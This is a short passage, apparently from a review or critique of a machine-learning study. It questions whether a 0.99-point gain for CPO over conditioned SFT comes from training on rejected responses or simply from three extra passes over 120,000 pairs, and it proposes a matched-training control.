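CPO trains on both preferred and rejected responses, and its gain of 0.99 points over conditioned SFT is the best evidence here that rejected responses add something imitation misses. But its second stage also added three passes over 120,000 pairs, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Giving the SFT model the same amount of extra training on only the preferred responses could separate the two effects.
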